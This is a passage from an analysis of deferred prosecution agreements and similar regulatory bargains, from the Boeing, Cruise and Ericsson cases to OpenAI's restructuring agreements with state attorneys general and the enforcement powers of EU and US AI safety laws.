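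Prosecutors charged Cruise with filing a false record to influence a federal investigation. Under the DPA, Cruise admitted the charge and paid a $500,000 fine. It also agreed to cooperate, set up a safety compliance programme and send prosecutors an annual report for three years. Cruise got credit for promptly telling the government about its internal investigation, but this was cooperation rather than self-reporting, because Cruise already knew that the government had opened its own investigation. Cruise cooperated extensively. It published its investigators' findings, shared some legally privileged documents and made witnesses available, and the employees it held responsible left the company.

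The fine was tiny compared with the billions General Motors had spent on Cruise. Under federal law, the maximum fine for a company's felony is ordinarily $500,000, unless prosecutors can base it on what the company gained or what others lost. Cruise had already suffered far more damage from losing its California permits for driverless cars. The state suspended them three weeks after the crash, partly because officials believed the company had misrepresented the cars' safety, and Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide.

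In December 2024, less than a month after the DPA, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing the cost and the competition. It moved the work into its own driver-assistance programme. We can't tell from this case whether three years of annual reports would have made a robotaxi company more honest, because the business that the agreement was meant to reform shut down so soon.

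### Boeing

Boeing's case tested every stage of a DPA, including the response to a breach. The original offence concerned the 737 MAX and MCAS, software that could automatically push the plane's nose down. Boeing wanted the FAA to require only training that pilots could do on a tablet in a few hours, because simulator training would have made the plane more expensive for airlines. Boeing told the FAA group responsible for training requirements that MCAS worked only during an unusual high-speed manoeuvre. It later extended the software to nearly the plane's whole range of speeds and informed the FAA staff who certified the plane as airworthy, but not the training group.

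In November 2016, the chief technical pilot discovered the change in a simulator and wrote to a colleague, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", according to the statement of facts attached to the US Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025). From then on, the two pilots knew about the change and kept it from the training group. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people.

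The fine in the 2021 agreement equalled what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. A fine equal to the gain deters a company only if it is sure to be caught, but Boeing also had to pay compensation, which brought the total to $2.5 billion. Prosecutors considered a monitor unnecessary because they believed that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior management had not facilitated it. They also relied on reforms that Boeing had already begun and on its promise to report to them.

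The victims' families asked the trial judge, Reed O'Connor, to add a monitor. In February 2023 O'Connor found that prosecutors had broken the law by not consulting the families before the deal, but refused the request. He held that the court had no authority to add conditions (Nicodemus, 2023).

On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year term of Boeing's deferred prosecution agreement ended, a panel blew off a 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. Until then, prosecutors had seemed likely to drop the charge against Boeing, according to AP. On 14 May, they said Boeing had breached the agreement.

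The prosecutors' written grounds concern Boeing's factories and do not mention the blowout. Before Boeing delivers a 737 MAX in the United States, an employee certifies to the FAA that it is airworthy, relying on records that mechanics "stamp" to show each job is done. Boeing had received hundreds of internal reports of improper stamping and responded with training and reminders, but did not do enough to test whether they worked. In about April 2024 it told prosecutors about false stamps at its South Carolina plant, made by employees who did not understand the rules. Prosecutors also faulted senior executives for prioritising moving planes through the factory over doing the work in the right order. They concluded that Boeing had never properly extended its anti-fraud programme to manufacturing.

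Boeing reported to prosecutors throughout the three years in which these problems persisted. No one can know whether a monitor would have caught them, but a monitor with access to the internal complaints would have had the chance. The timing suggests that prosecutors looked harder only because of an accident.

What followed was a series of settlements:

| | 2021 agreement | 2024 plea agreement | 2025 agreement |
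|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | None if Boeing complied | Guilty plea | None if Boeing complies |
| Fine | $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million |
| Oversight | Boeing's own reports | Independent monitor | Consultant chosen by Boeing |
| Length | Three years | Three years' probation | Two years |
| Outcome | Prosecutors declared a breach | Judge rejected it | Judge dismissed the charge |

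A judge has more power over a guilty plea than over a DPA, and O'Connor used that power to reject Boeing's plea deal in December 2024. OPB's *Court rejects Boeing plea deal stemming from 737 Max crashes* (2024) quotes his two main objections, that the agreement gave the court too small a role in choosing and supervising the monitor, and that it required the choice to follow the Justice Department's diversity policy.

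In May 2025, under a new administration, prosecutors and Boeing returned with a new deal that dropped the guilty plea. It was a non-prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors promise not to pursue a case at all while the company complies. Boeing would pay the further fine and another $444.5 million to the families, and spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety, counting what it had spent since July 2024. The prosecutors also committed not to pursue the admitted conduct even if the judge refused to dismiss the charge, so a refusal would have left a charge that nobody was going to prosecute.

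O'Connor dismissed the criminal case against Boeing on 6 November 2025, although he rejected most of the prosecutors' reasons for dropping it. In the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), he agreed with the victims' families that the settlement "fails to secure the necessary accountability". A year earlier, prosecutors had insisted that Boeing could not reform without an independent monitor, but they now trusted it to pick its own consultant. O'Connor called their argument that a jury might acquit "unserious", because they held a confession signed by Boeing's chief executive and the company had agreed that prosecutors alone would decide whether it was in breach. But precedent allowed him to refuse a dismissal only if the prosecutors had acted in bad faith, given no real reasons or failed to consult the victims.

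The families lost their appeal on 31 March 2026, when the Fifth Circuit held that their complaint about the 2021 agreement no longer mattered because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement. The same court had rejected their challenge as premature in 2023. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the courts had ruled the challenge too early and then too late. The appeal judges also held that victims' rights law gave them no power to review whether the dismissal served the public, but confirmed that prosecutors can charge Boeing again if it breaches the new agreement. The court refused a rehearing in May, and the decision became final on 18 June, according to the US Department of Justice's case chronology, *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

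WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reported that Boeing's lawyer said at the appeal hearing that more than 60 families supported the deal and dozens more did not oppose it. O'Connor may share the blame for the outcome. Radical Compliance's *Boeing Settlement Prepares for Landing* argues that Boeing would have had a conviction and a monitor if the judge had accepted the 2024 plea. That seems right, and it complicates the case for British-style approval, because a judge can reject a weak agreement but can't make prosecutors bring back a stronger one.

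The signed confession also turned out to be less useful than one would expect from the text of the DPA, because it made a conviction much easier to get but prosecutors still had to choose to seek one.

### Ericsson

Prosecutors carried out their threat to prosecute Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company. It had signed a DPA in December 2019 over bribes in several countries, paid American authorities a total of more than $1 billion and accepted a monitor. Such deals are valuable to prosecutors largely because the company must give them information they can use to pursue the individuals responsible.

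Ericsson broke that part of the agreement twice. In October 2021 prosecutors notified it that it had failed to provide certain documents and information. In March 2022 they notified it of a second breach, over its conduct in Iraq. Ericsson's investigators had examined in 2019 whether money spent moving equipment through Iraq had reached the Islamic State group, but the company did not properly disclose their findings before signing the DPA. Journalists published details from a leaked report shortly before the second notice.

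In March 2023 Ericsson agreed to plead guilty to the bribery charges that the DPA had deferred and to pay about $207 million, which cancelled the discount it had received in 2019 for cooperating. It had also agreed to keep its monitor for another year. Ericsson's earlier admission of the facts left it little to contest, as prosecutors intend.

Prosecutors punished a failure to disclose, even though a monitor was already in place and neither breach was a new bribe. Failing to disclose is the kind of breach that most undermines such an agreement. But the process was slow, taking 17 months from the first notice to the plea agreement.

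### When prosecutors should write a company's rules

Prosecutors who sign a DPA act partly as regulators. They can require a company to reorganise its compliance staff, add directors or change how it does business, without any law or public rule specifying the requirements. Arlen and Kahan call these requirements mandates and conclude in *Corporate Governance Regulation through Nonprosecution* that prosecutors impose them more often than is justified. They cite Alexander and Cohen's count of 157 deferred and non-prosecution agreements with public companies or their subsidiaries from 1997 to 2011, of which 91 included compliance mandates.

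Arlen and Kahan compare mandates with ordinary corporate liability. Under ordinary liability, all companies are told in advance what they are expected to do, such as prevent crime, report it and cooperate with investigators. A company that falls short pays a larger fine if one of its employees commits a crime. A mandate is imposed on a single company after a crime, and the company could not have known beforehand what it would require. The company can also be prosecuted for neglecting the mandate even if nobody commits another crime.

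For most companies, they argue, the ordinary system is better. If the fine is large enough, a company that wants to make money will find the cheapest effective way to police itself, and it knows its own business better than a prosecutor does. A weak compliance programme therefore does not by itself justify a mandate, although Justice Department policy treated it as sufficient.

The exception is a company whose managers benefit personally from weak policing that harms the company, a problem Arlen and Kahan call policing agency costs. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's sales may prefer not to know how the sales team makes them, and a fine on the shareholders won't change that. A regulator usually can't identify these companies in advance, but a prosecutor who has spent two years reading a company's emails can often tell whether it has the problem.

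They give three signs that a mandate is probably unnecessary: a controlling shareholder has the power and the motive to keep managers in line; senior managers reported the wrongdoing before anyone threatened to expose it, and then cooperated fully; or the company has changed fundamentally since the crime, for instance through a takeover. Where a mandate is justified, it should do more than tell the company to improve its culture. It should either give named people precise duties that they can expect to answer for, or move the policing to people with less to gain from laxity, such as outside directors or a monitor.

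Cruise was a doubtful candidate for a mandate by this test, since it had a controlling owner and the employees responsible had left. Boeing is harder to judge. Prosecutors in 2021 thought that senior managers had not been involved, which is a reason not to impose a monitor. Executives who favoured output over careful record-keeping may have been pursuing their own bonuses, or they may have been acting in the company's interest, if Boeing expected to earn more from fast production than it would lose in fines. In the second case, Arlen and Kahan's reasoning supports a bigger fine.

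Their argument depends on fines that are big enough, which may be impossible for the worst harms because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. The case for duties that apply before any harm occurs is therefore stronger for a developer of dangerous AI systems than for an ordinary company, but a law binding every developer could impose those duties just as well as a prosecutor could.

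### Monitors, and the HSBC reports

Companies resist monitors partly because they have to pay for them. They also "fear a free agent roaming around in their files," the Columbia law professor John Coffee told AP in 2024. He added that monitors are ineffective if they can't go directly to the court when a company breaks its promises. In Boeing's proposed plea, the monitor would have written a confidential annual report for the government and filed only a summary with the court.

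The leading dispute over such secrecy involved the British bank HSBC, which in 2012 admitted failing to stop Mexican and Colombian drug traffickers from laundering at least $881 million through it. HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion and accept a five-year DPA with a monitor. John Gleeson, the federal judge in New York who approved the agreement, claimed the power to supervise it and had the government file the monitor's first annual report with the court. The public saw only a short summary, which said the bank's progress had been too slow in some areas.

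An HSBC mortgage customer wrote to the court asking to see the full report. In January 2016 Gleeson ordered its release with sensitive passages removed. The bank and the Justice Department appealed. They had argued that employees would stop speaking frankly to the monitor, that criminals would learn where the bank's controls were weak, and that foreign regulators would stop sharing information. In July 2017 the appeals court blocked the release for a different reason. It held that the judge had no general power to supervise a DPA, so the report was not a court document that the public had a right to see.

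Prosecutors had the charges dismissed when the term ended that December. Outsiders could not compare that decision with the monitor's findings, so they could not tell whether HSBC had earned the dismissal or prosecutors had let the matter go. Other banks could not learn from the problems the monitor described. Researchers could not study the report either, though monitors' reports are probably the best evidence of whether companies change under a DPA.

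Some of the arguments for secrecy were good, but they support removing the dangerous passages from the report, as Gleeson proposed, rather than withholding all of it. A list of the gaps in a bank's defences against money laundering would help launderers, just as a list of the gaps in an AI developer's security would help thieves.

### Repeat offenders and rare breaches

Prosecutors have signed several hundred deferred and non-prosecution agreements with companies since the 1990s but have seldom declared a breach. Apart from Boeing and Ericsson, the best-known case is the Swiss bank UBS, which pleaded guilty in 2015 after prosecutors terminated an agreement over interest-rate rigging. Some breaches only extend the agreement's term. Compliance Week's *All Deferred Prosecution Agreement articles*, a running list of news reports, includes the case of Deutsche Bank, whose monitor stayed until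 February 2023 after prosecutors found that the bank had breached a 2021 agreement.

A low rate of declared breaches could mean that companies nearly always comply. It could also mean that nobody looks closely, or that prosecutors ignore breaches they know about because declaring one commits them to a difficult case against a company they had chosen not to try. In Boeing's case, the problems behind the breach had existed for most of the agreement's term before prosecutors acted.

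The figures on repeat offending are also poor. In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said that 10% to 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements with the Justice Department involved companies that had settled with it before. Boeing already had a criminal conviction from 1989 and a non-prosecution agreement from 2006 when it signed its DPA in 2021.

Monaco's figure is the share of settlements that involve a previous offender. It is often misread as a failure rate for DPAs, which would be the share of offenders who offend again. Suppose 100 companies settle in one decade and ten of them settle again in the next. Those ten make up 10% of the second decade's settlements if there are 100 in all, but 20% if there are only 50, even though 10% of the original companies settled again in both cases.

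Size also distorts the comparison. A bank with 200,000 employees in 60 countries will produce more crimes than a small firm with equally good controls, and large companies sign many of these agreements. A company under a DPA must also report its own misconduct and may have a monitor looking for it, so investigators will find a larger share of its misconduct than they would at a company under less scrutiny.

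Comparing companies that got DPAs with companies that pleaded guilty isn't a fair test of DPAs, because prosecutors choose who gets them. They favour companies that cooperate and have already begun to reform, which would probably offend less anyway. Nobody has assigned companies to DPAs at random, as researchers did with probationers in Hawaii. The evidence rules out the claim that a DPA reliably reforms a company, but it doesn't establish whether companies behave better or worse under one than they would have after a conviction.

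### Too big to prosecute

Critics object that DPAs let the largest companies negotiate a payment to avoid a criminal record, when a small firm whose managers defrauded a regulator would expect to face trial. In 2013 Eric Holder, then the US attorney general, told senators that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because charges could damage the economy. A company that expects this treatment has less reason to fear prosecution if it breaches a DPA.

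Defenders reply that a conviction punishes the wrong people. The standard example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002 after it was indicted and convicted for obstructing the investigation of its client Enron. Thousands of employees who had never worked on Enron's accounts lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. A convicted company can also lose government contracts or licences, which may hurt its customers as much as its owners. Prosecutors long worried that an indictment could destroy a large public company, according to Brandon Garrett, a Duke University law professor quoted by AP. He said the concern that some companies had become "too big to jail" took hold only after the 2008 financial crisis.

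Andersen was an unusual case because its business depended on trust and a convicted accounting firm could not audit public companies. The lawyer Gabriel Markoff studied public companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. Ericsson also kept selling telecoms equipment after pleading guilty. Prosecutors may have spared the companies most likely to collapse, so these cases don't prove that every company would survive a conviction. But they do suggest that prosecutors can convict large companies more often than Andersen's collapse implies.

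In 2017, the engine maker Rolls-Royce sought a British judge's approval for a DPA over decades of bribery. The judge, Brian Leveson, wrote that if Rolls-Royce escaped prosecution, it was hard to see when any company would face it. He still approved the agreement, citing the company's extraordinary cooperation, its new management, and the effect a conviction would have on innocent people. Rolls-Royce paid £497 million. Even with a judge in charge, a very large company avoided conviction for very serious crimes, but the public could read the judge's reasons.

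Prosecuting individuals would avoid much of the harm to bystanders, and neither of Boeing's agreements protected its employees from prosecution. But in a large organisation, the people prosecutors can tie to a crime are often not the ones who set the organisation's priorities. A jury acquitted the one Boeing pilot prosecutors put on trial over the 737 MAX. His main defence was that Boeing had made him a scapegoat for its own failures.

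## Agreements in which regulators hold back from acting against AI developers

Civil authorities can make the same kind of bargain as prosecutors without charging anyone with a crime. The authority holds back an action it could take, and the company accepts terms in return. This is called a deferral arrangement, and a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) is the criminal version. The most important case involving an AI developer came in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in exchange for promises about safety and control.

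### Why OpenAI needed two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) benefits all of humanity. It later raised money through a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning that company into a public benefit corporation, a business whose charter names a public goal alongside profit. Under that plan, the nonprofit would have run charitable projects and lost control of the business.

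Most companies could recapitalize without asking a state official, but attorneys general supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a nonprofit's intended beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in that state. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes similar promises to benefit humanity from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but neither company began as a charity, so no attorney general has had the same power over them.

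After pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that its nonprofit would stay in control. The California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI that October. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October.

Bonta agreed in the memorandum not to object to the restructuring, provided that OpenAI had left out no material facts, no changes made its information out of date, and the nonprofit's board approved. Bonta also relied on OpenAI's promises and on the deal being financially fair to the nonprofit.

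### What OpenAI promised

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special shares in the new company, OpenAI Group. These shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, as well as a power to remove them. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, gives OpenAI's view that the nonprofit remains in control and now has a stake worth about $130 billion to spend on its mission. (Bret Taylor chairs both boards.)

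Not For Private Gain, a coalition that has criticised the restructuring from the start, considers this control weaker than it sounds. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that other shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation can also give up its special shares.

On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A Safety and Security Committee of Foundation directors oversees how all of OpenAI develops and deploys its models. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit release. The committee's chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot serve as a director of OpenAI Group, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the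 information its directors get.

On paper, this is a stronger check than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which leaves the decision on safeguards to senior management. But outsiders can't tell how far the committee's authority extends. The memorandum refers to a September 2024 board resolution for the committee's existing powers and requires a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI had to send Bonta the contract, but the coalition reports that neither document is public.

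OpenAI also accepted several duties to report:

- OpenAI Group must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates its progress toward the mission.
- Foundation directors must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company executives four times a year. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations for these meetings.
- The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of its special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California.

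For transactions that require this notice, Bonta's office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. But the memorandum doesn't specifically require OpenAI to report safety incidents or releases the committee has blocked. An annual report could arguably demonstrate progress toward the mission by describing new medical research, without mentioning either.

### What the attorneys general can do about a breach

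The memorandum sets no fine. If Bonta believes that OpenAI has broken a promise, he can take the dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, where a judge would decide whether there was a breach and what the remedy should be. The judge could presumably order OpenAI to take a specific step, such as publishing a report. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and Bonta reserved all his other rights. Delaware's position seems similar. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reports that both attorneys general made their decision not to object depend on the conditions and reserved the right to go to court.

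Attorneys general can also act against nonprofit directors who neglect their duties. The coalition argues that this power would cover a safety committee that let OpenAI release a dangerous model for commercial reasons. To win such a case, an attorney general would need evidence of why the committee approved the release, and most of that evidence would be inside OpenAI.

The attorneys general had the most leverage before the restructuring closed, when they could threaten to block something OpenAI badly wanted. They can't make that threat again. Prosecutors who sign a DPA keep the original charge on file until the term ends, whereas Bonta gave up his objection on the first day. He could still argue that his agreement was void because OpenAI had hidden material facts. But a judge would probably hesitate to undo the restructuring after investors had bought shares in the new company, just as regulators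 hesitate to take a television station off the air.

A public sale of shares, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner, could restore some of this leverage. Buyers would worry about an unresolved dispute with an attorney general, and parts of the transaction might require 21 days' notice.

### The first year of the OpenAI agreements

Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the safety committee had used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted. This is the best evidence that the committee is more than a formality, although it comes from the committee's own chair. The coalition could not establish when or why the committee made the two formal requests. The committee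 existed before the restructuring, so those requests may predate the agreements.

OpenAI had promised to have a second independent director, who would serve only on the Foundation's board, by 28 October 2026. Every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, an arrangement that OpenAI's *Our structure* defends as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The two directors OpenAI appointed in July joined both boards. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, who had led its research on aligning AI with human interests from 2017 to 2021. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join the safety committee and be only a non-voting observer on the company's board. It presented the appointment as building on the commitments made to the two attorneys general.

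Whether this kept the promise depends on which state's wording applies. Delaware's summary requires two Foundation directors who don't serve on the company's board, and Kolter and Christiano meet that requirement. California's memorandum requires a "current" Foundation director, in addition to Kolter, to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means as of October 2025, one of the existing directors had to leave the company's board, and none had done so by the time critics reviewed the agreement in October 2026. OpenAI's description fits this stricter reading, because it said a second director would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone.

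The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, but objects that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still have duties to both organisations. An outsider may be more independent than a director who has just left the company's board, so OpenAI's choice probably served the promise's purpose well.

The annual report is a more serious test. Not For Private Gain expected the first one around the anniversary in late October 2026. It had found none by September, and there was no public sign of one in early December. The memorandum gives no date for the first report, so its absence isn't yet a clear breach. OpenAI could argue that a report published by the end of December would satisfy a duty to report annually.

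In September 2026 the coalition, a determined critic of OpenAI, reviewed all twenty promises and could not establish a definite breach, but it could confirm compliance with only five. It presumed compliance with eight more because it had no evidence of a breach. It called three "potentially noncompliant": the duty to consider only the mission on safety issues, the duty to give the Foundation enough staff and resources, and the promise of a mostly independent company board. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. On staffing, the coalition found no sign that the Foundation had employed anyone to help the committee's part-time members oversee the company.

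In November 2026 California Attorney General Bonta sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group over the break-in at Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which bind even companies that have never signed an agreement. The lawsuit shows that Bonta gave up very little when he agreed not to oppose the restructuring.

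The complaint also casts doubt on how well the promise to provide timely information worked. Bonta's office had a right to regular meetings but still resorted to subpoenas, and it alleges that OpenAI responded mostly with public material and redacted messages. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI disputes this account, saying that it had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to do so.

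### Binding commitments under Article 93(3) of the EU AI Act

The European Commission can make a similar bargain over the risks of a particular model. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers during these talks to take measures against a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding under Article 93(3) and declare that there are "no further grounds for action".

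Systemic risks are the large-scale dangers of the most capable models, such as help with building chemical weapons. Article 93(3) covers only the developers of those models and only commitments to reduce such risks. A company facing action over its copyright policy, for example, could not use the article to settle the case.

The Commission has used this kind of settlement for years in competition cases, where the law lets it reopen a case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or the company supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Article 93 lists no conditions for reopening. Suppose a developer promises to block requests for help with pathogens, and the Commission closes the case. A year later, researchers show that the block is easy to evade. The Commission could treat this as a new risk and start again, but the developer could reply that the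 Commission had already found no further grounds for action. To avoid that argument, the Commission would need to write conditions for reopening into each decision.

It is also unclear what penalty a developer would face for breaking a binding commitment. Competition law expressly allows the Commission to fine a company for breaking one. The AI Act allows fines for infringing the Act and for failing to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", but a commitment is something the developer offered. The Commission could argue that its decision turned the offer into a request, or it could prove that the same conduct infringed the Act. Having to prove an infringement would remove much of the advantage of a settlement.

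In 2009, Microsoft responded to a competition case by promising the European Commission that it would show European users of Windows a screen offering rival web browsers. A software update in 2011 left the screen out, and about 15 million users did not see it over the following 14 months. Microsoft told the Commission in December 2011 that it was keeping its promise, but the Commission learned from outside information that it was not. In 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, without having to prove the original competition case. Anyone with a new copy of Windows could have noticed that the screen was missing, whereas customers would see no difference if an AI developer quietly stopped monitoring its internal systems.

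The Commission has had its Article 93 powers only since 2 August 2026. Commitments in competition cases often take more than a year to negotiate, so a decision under Article 93(3) by December would be surprising.

### A year of EU duties without fines

The Commission's power was so new because the EU had introduced the duties before the penalties. From 2 August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models had to document them and adopt a copyright policy, and developers of the most capable models also had to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission could investigate and fine them only from 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

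The Commission also made an offer to companies that signed its code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. During the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the code as acting in good faith, and would help them comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The offer gave companies a reason to sign early, and the Commission gave up little by making it because it could not have fined them that year anyway.

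A delay of this kind can still change behaviour before fines are possible. A company that needs nine months to build a risk-assessment system has to start by November 2025 to be ready for August 2026. The threat of a fine is much weaker for a single event that ends before the deadline. European law generally forbids retroactive punishment, so the Commission probably can't fine a company for a breach that began and ended during the first year, though it could if the breach continued into August. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July 2026, a few weeks before the fines became available.

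### Cure periods

Some laws give every company a chance to avoid a penalty by fixing the problem. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. If the attorney general suspects a violation, he must notify the company in writing and wait 60 days before suing. He can't sue if the company fixes the violation within that time, documents how it did so, changes its internal policies to prevent a repeat, and confirms this in a written statement.

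A company that doesn't fix a curable violation, or that breaks its written statement, faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 per violation. The penalty for a violation that can't be cured is $80,000 to $200,000. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day. Courts decide which violations are curable.

Cure periods save a regulator time and protect companies that misunderstood a new rule. California's privacy law used to give companies 30 days to fix a violation after receiving a notice. In July 2021 the state's attorney general reported that 75% of notified companies had done so in time, and that the rest were still within their 30 days or under investigation. The cosmetics retailer Sephora did not fix the problem and paid $1.2 million in 2022 to settle. These figures cover only companies that the state had caught, so they don't measure how many others waited for a notice before complying.

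A company that cares only about money has good reason to wait until it is caught before complying. If a developer earns $1 million a month from an unlawful feature, the attorney general notices after a year, and the developer removes the feature within 60 days, it has earned at least $12 million and pays no penalty. Because the law punishes only developers that refuse to stop, the chance that a first breach leads to a penalty (p × q in the compliance condition) is almost zero, however good the attorney general is at detecting breaches. California ended its automatic cure period for privacy violations in 2023, after companies had had three years to learn the rules.

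### How these arrangements compare with a DPA

All of these arrangements lack something that makes a DPA enforceable.

| Arrangement | Admitted facts | Fixed penalty | Outside monitor | Who declares a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | Yes, in a signed statement | No fixed sum, but trial on the original charge | Sometimes | Prosecutors in the US, a judge in the UK |
| California's memorandum with OpenAI | No | No | No | A San Francisco judge |
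| Article 93(3) commitments | Not required | No, only a maximum (3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher), if the fining power applies | Not required | The Commission, subject to the EU courts |
| The EU's first year | No | None available | No | Nobody with the power to impose a fine |
| Texas cure period | No, but the company must confirm the fix in writing | A range set by law | No | A court, after the attorney general sues |

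The memorandum understandably contains no admission, since OpenAI had no crime to admit when it signed. But the two sides could have agreed on other facts that would be useful in court, such as which decisions need the safety committee's approval. They could also have set a daily payment for late reports. A monitor could have told Bonta whether the committee received the information it needed.

The civil arrangements have some advantages too. An authority can use them before anyone has committed a crime or caused harm, which matters for risks as serious as those in Article 93(3). The OpenAI memorandum has no end date, so OpenAI can't wait for it to expire, as a company under a three-year DPA can. A judge, rather than the official who negotiated it, decides whether OpenAI has broken it, which gives OpenAI the same protection as a company under a British DPA.

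## Penalties in AI law and their use so far

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that penalise AI developers for breaking safety duties, whether or not the developer has signed an agreement. By early December 2026, no fine under any of the four was publicly known. New York's and Illinois's laws had not yet taken effect, and California's biggest case against a developer relied on older statutes.

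### Four laws compared

The three state laws share most of their definitions and much of their wording. They cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Large developers, those whose revenue including affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

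California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), penalizes a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about the framework or about catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A false statement made in good faith is not a breach if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

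Smaller developers of frontier models have some of the same duties as large ones, including the duty not to mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clauses in California's law and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a frontier model and mislead the public about it without owing a penalty under either clause.

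| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be penalised | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Mainly large frontier developers | Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market |
| Main breaches | Breaking its own framework, missing documents or incident reports, misleading statements | The same | The same, and failing to get an annual outside audit | Breaking the Act's duties, or obstructing the Commission |
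| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2027 and 2028 | Fines from 2 August 2026 |

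Sources differ on the Illinois date. A summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, gives 1 January 2027, when incident reporting begins, while the law firm Cooley gives 1 January 2028. Both dates probably apply, because the framework and audit duties start in 2028 in the Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

New York cut the RAISE Act's maximum penalties by nine-tenths before the law took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The earlier version allowed up to $10 million for a developer's first violation and $30 million for any later one.

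A penalty of $1 million is trivial for the companies it covers. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, puts Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, or $1 million about every 26 minutes. The European maximum for a company with that revenue would be about $600 million.

California's total penalty could be higher if a court finds many violations. Suppose a developer leaves out a safeguard that its framework requires and keeps the model on sale for six months. SB 53 does not specify whether that is one violation or one for each day. It also provides only for monetary penalties, so an attorney general who wants a court to order the developer to restore the safeguard has to rely on another law.

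### From an information request to a fine in the EU

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models follow a rough sequence:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission requests documents and other information from the developer. It must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer.
2. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also use this power to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel.
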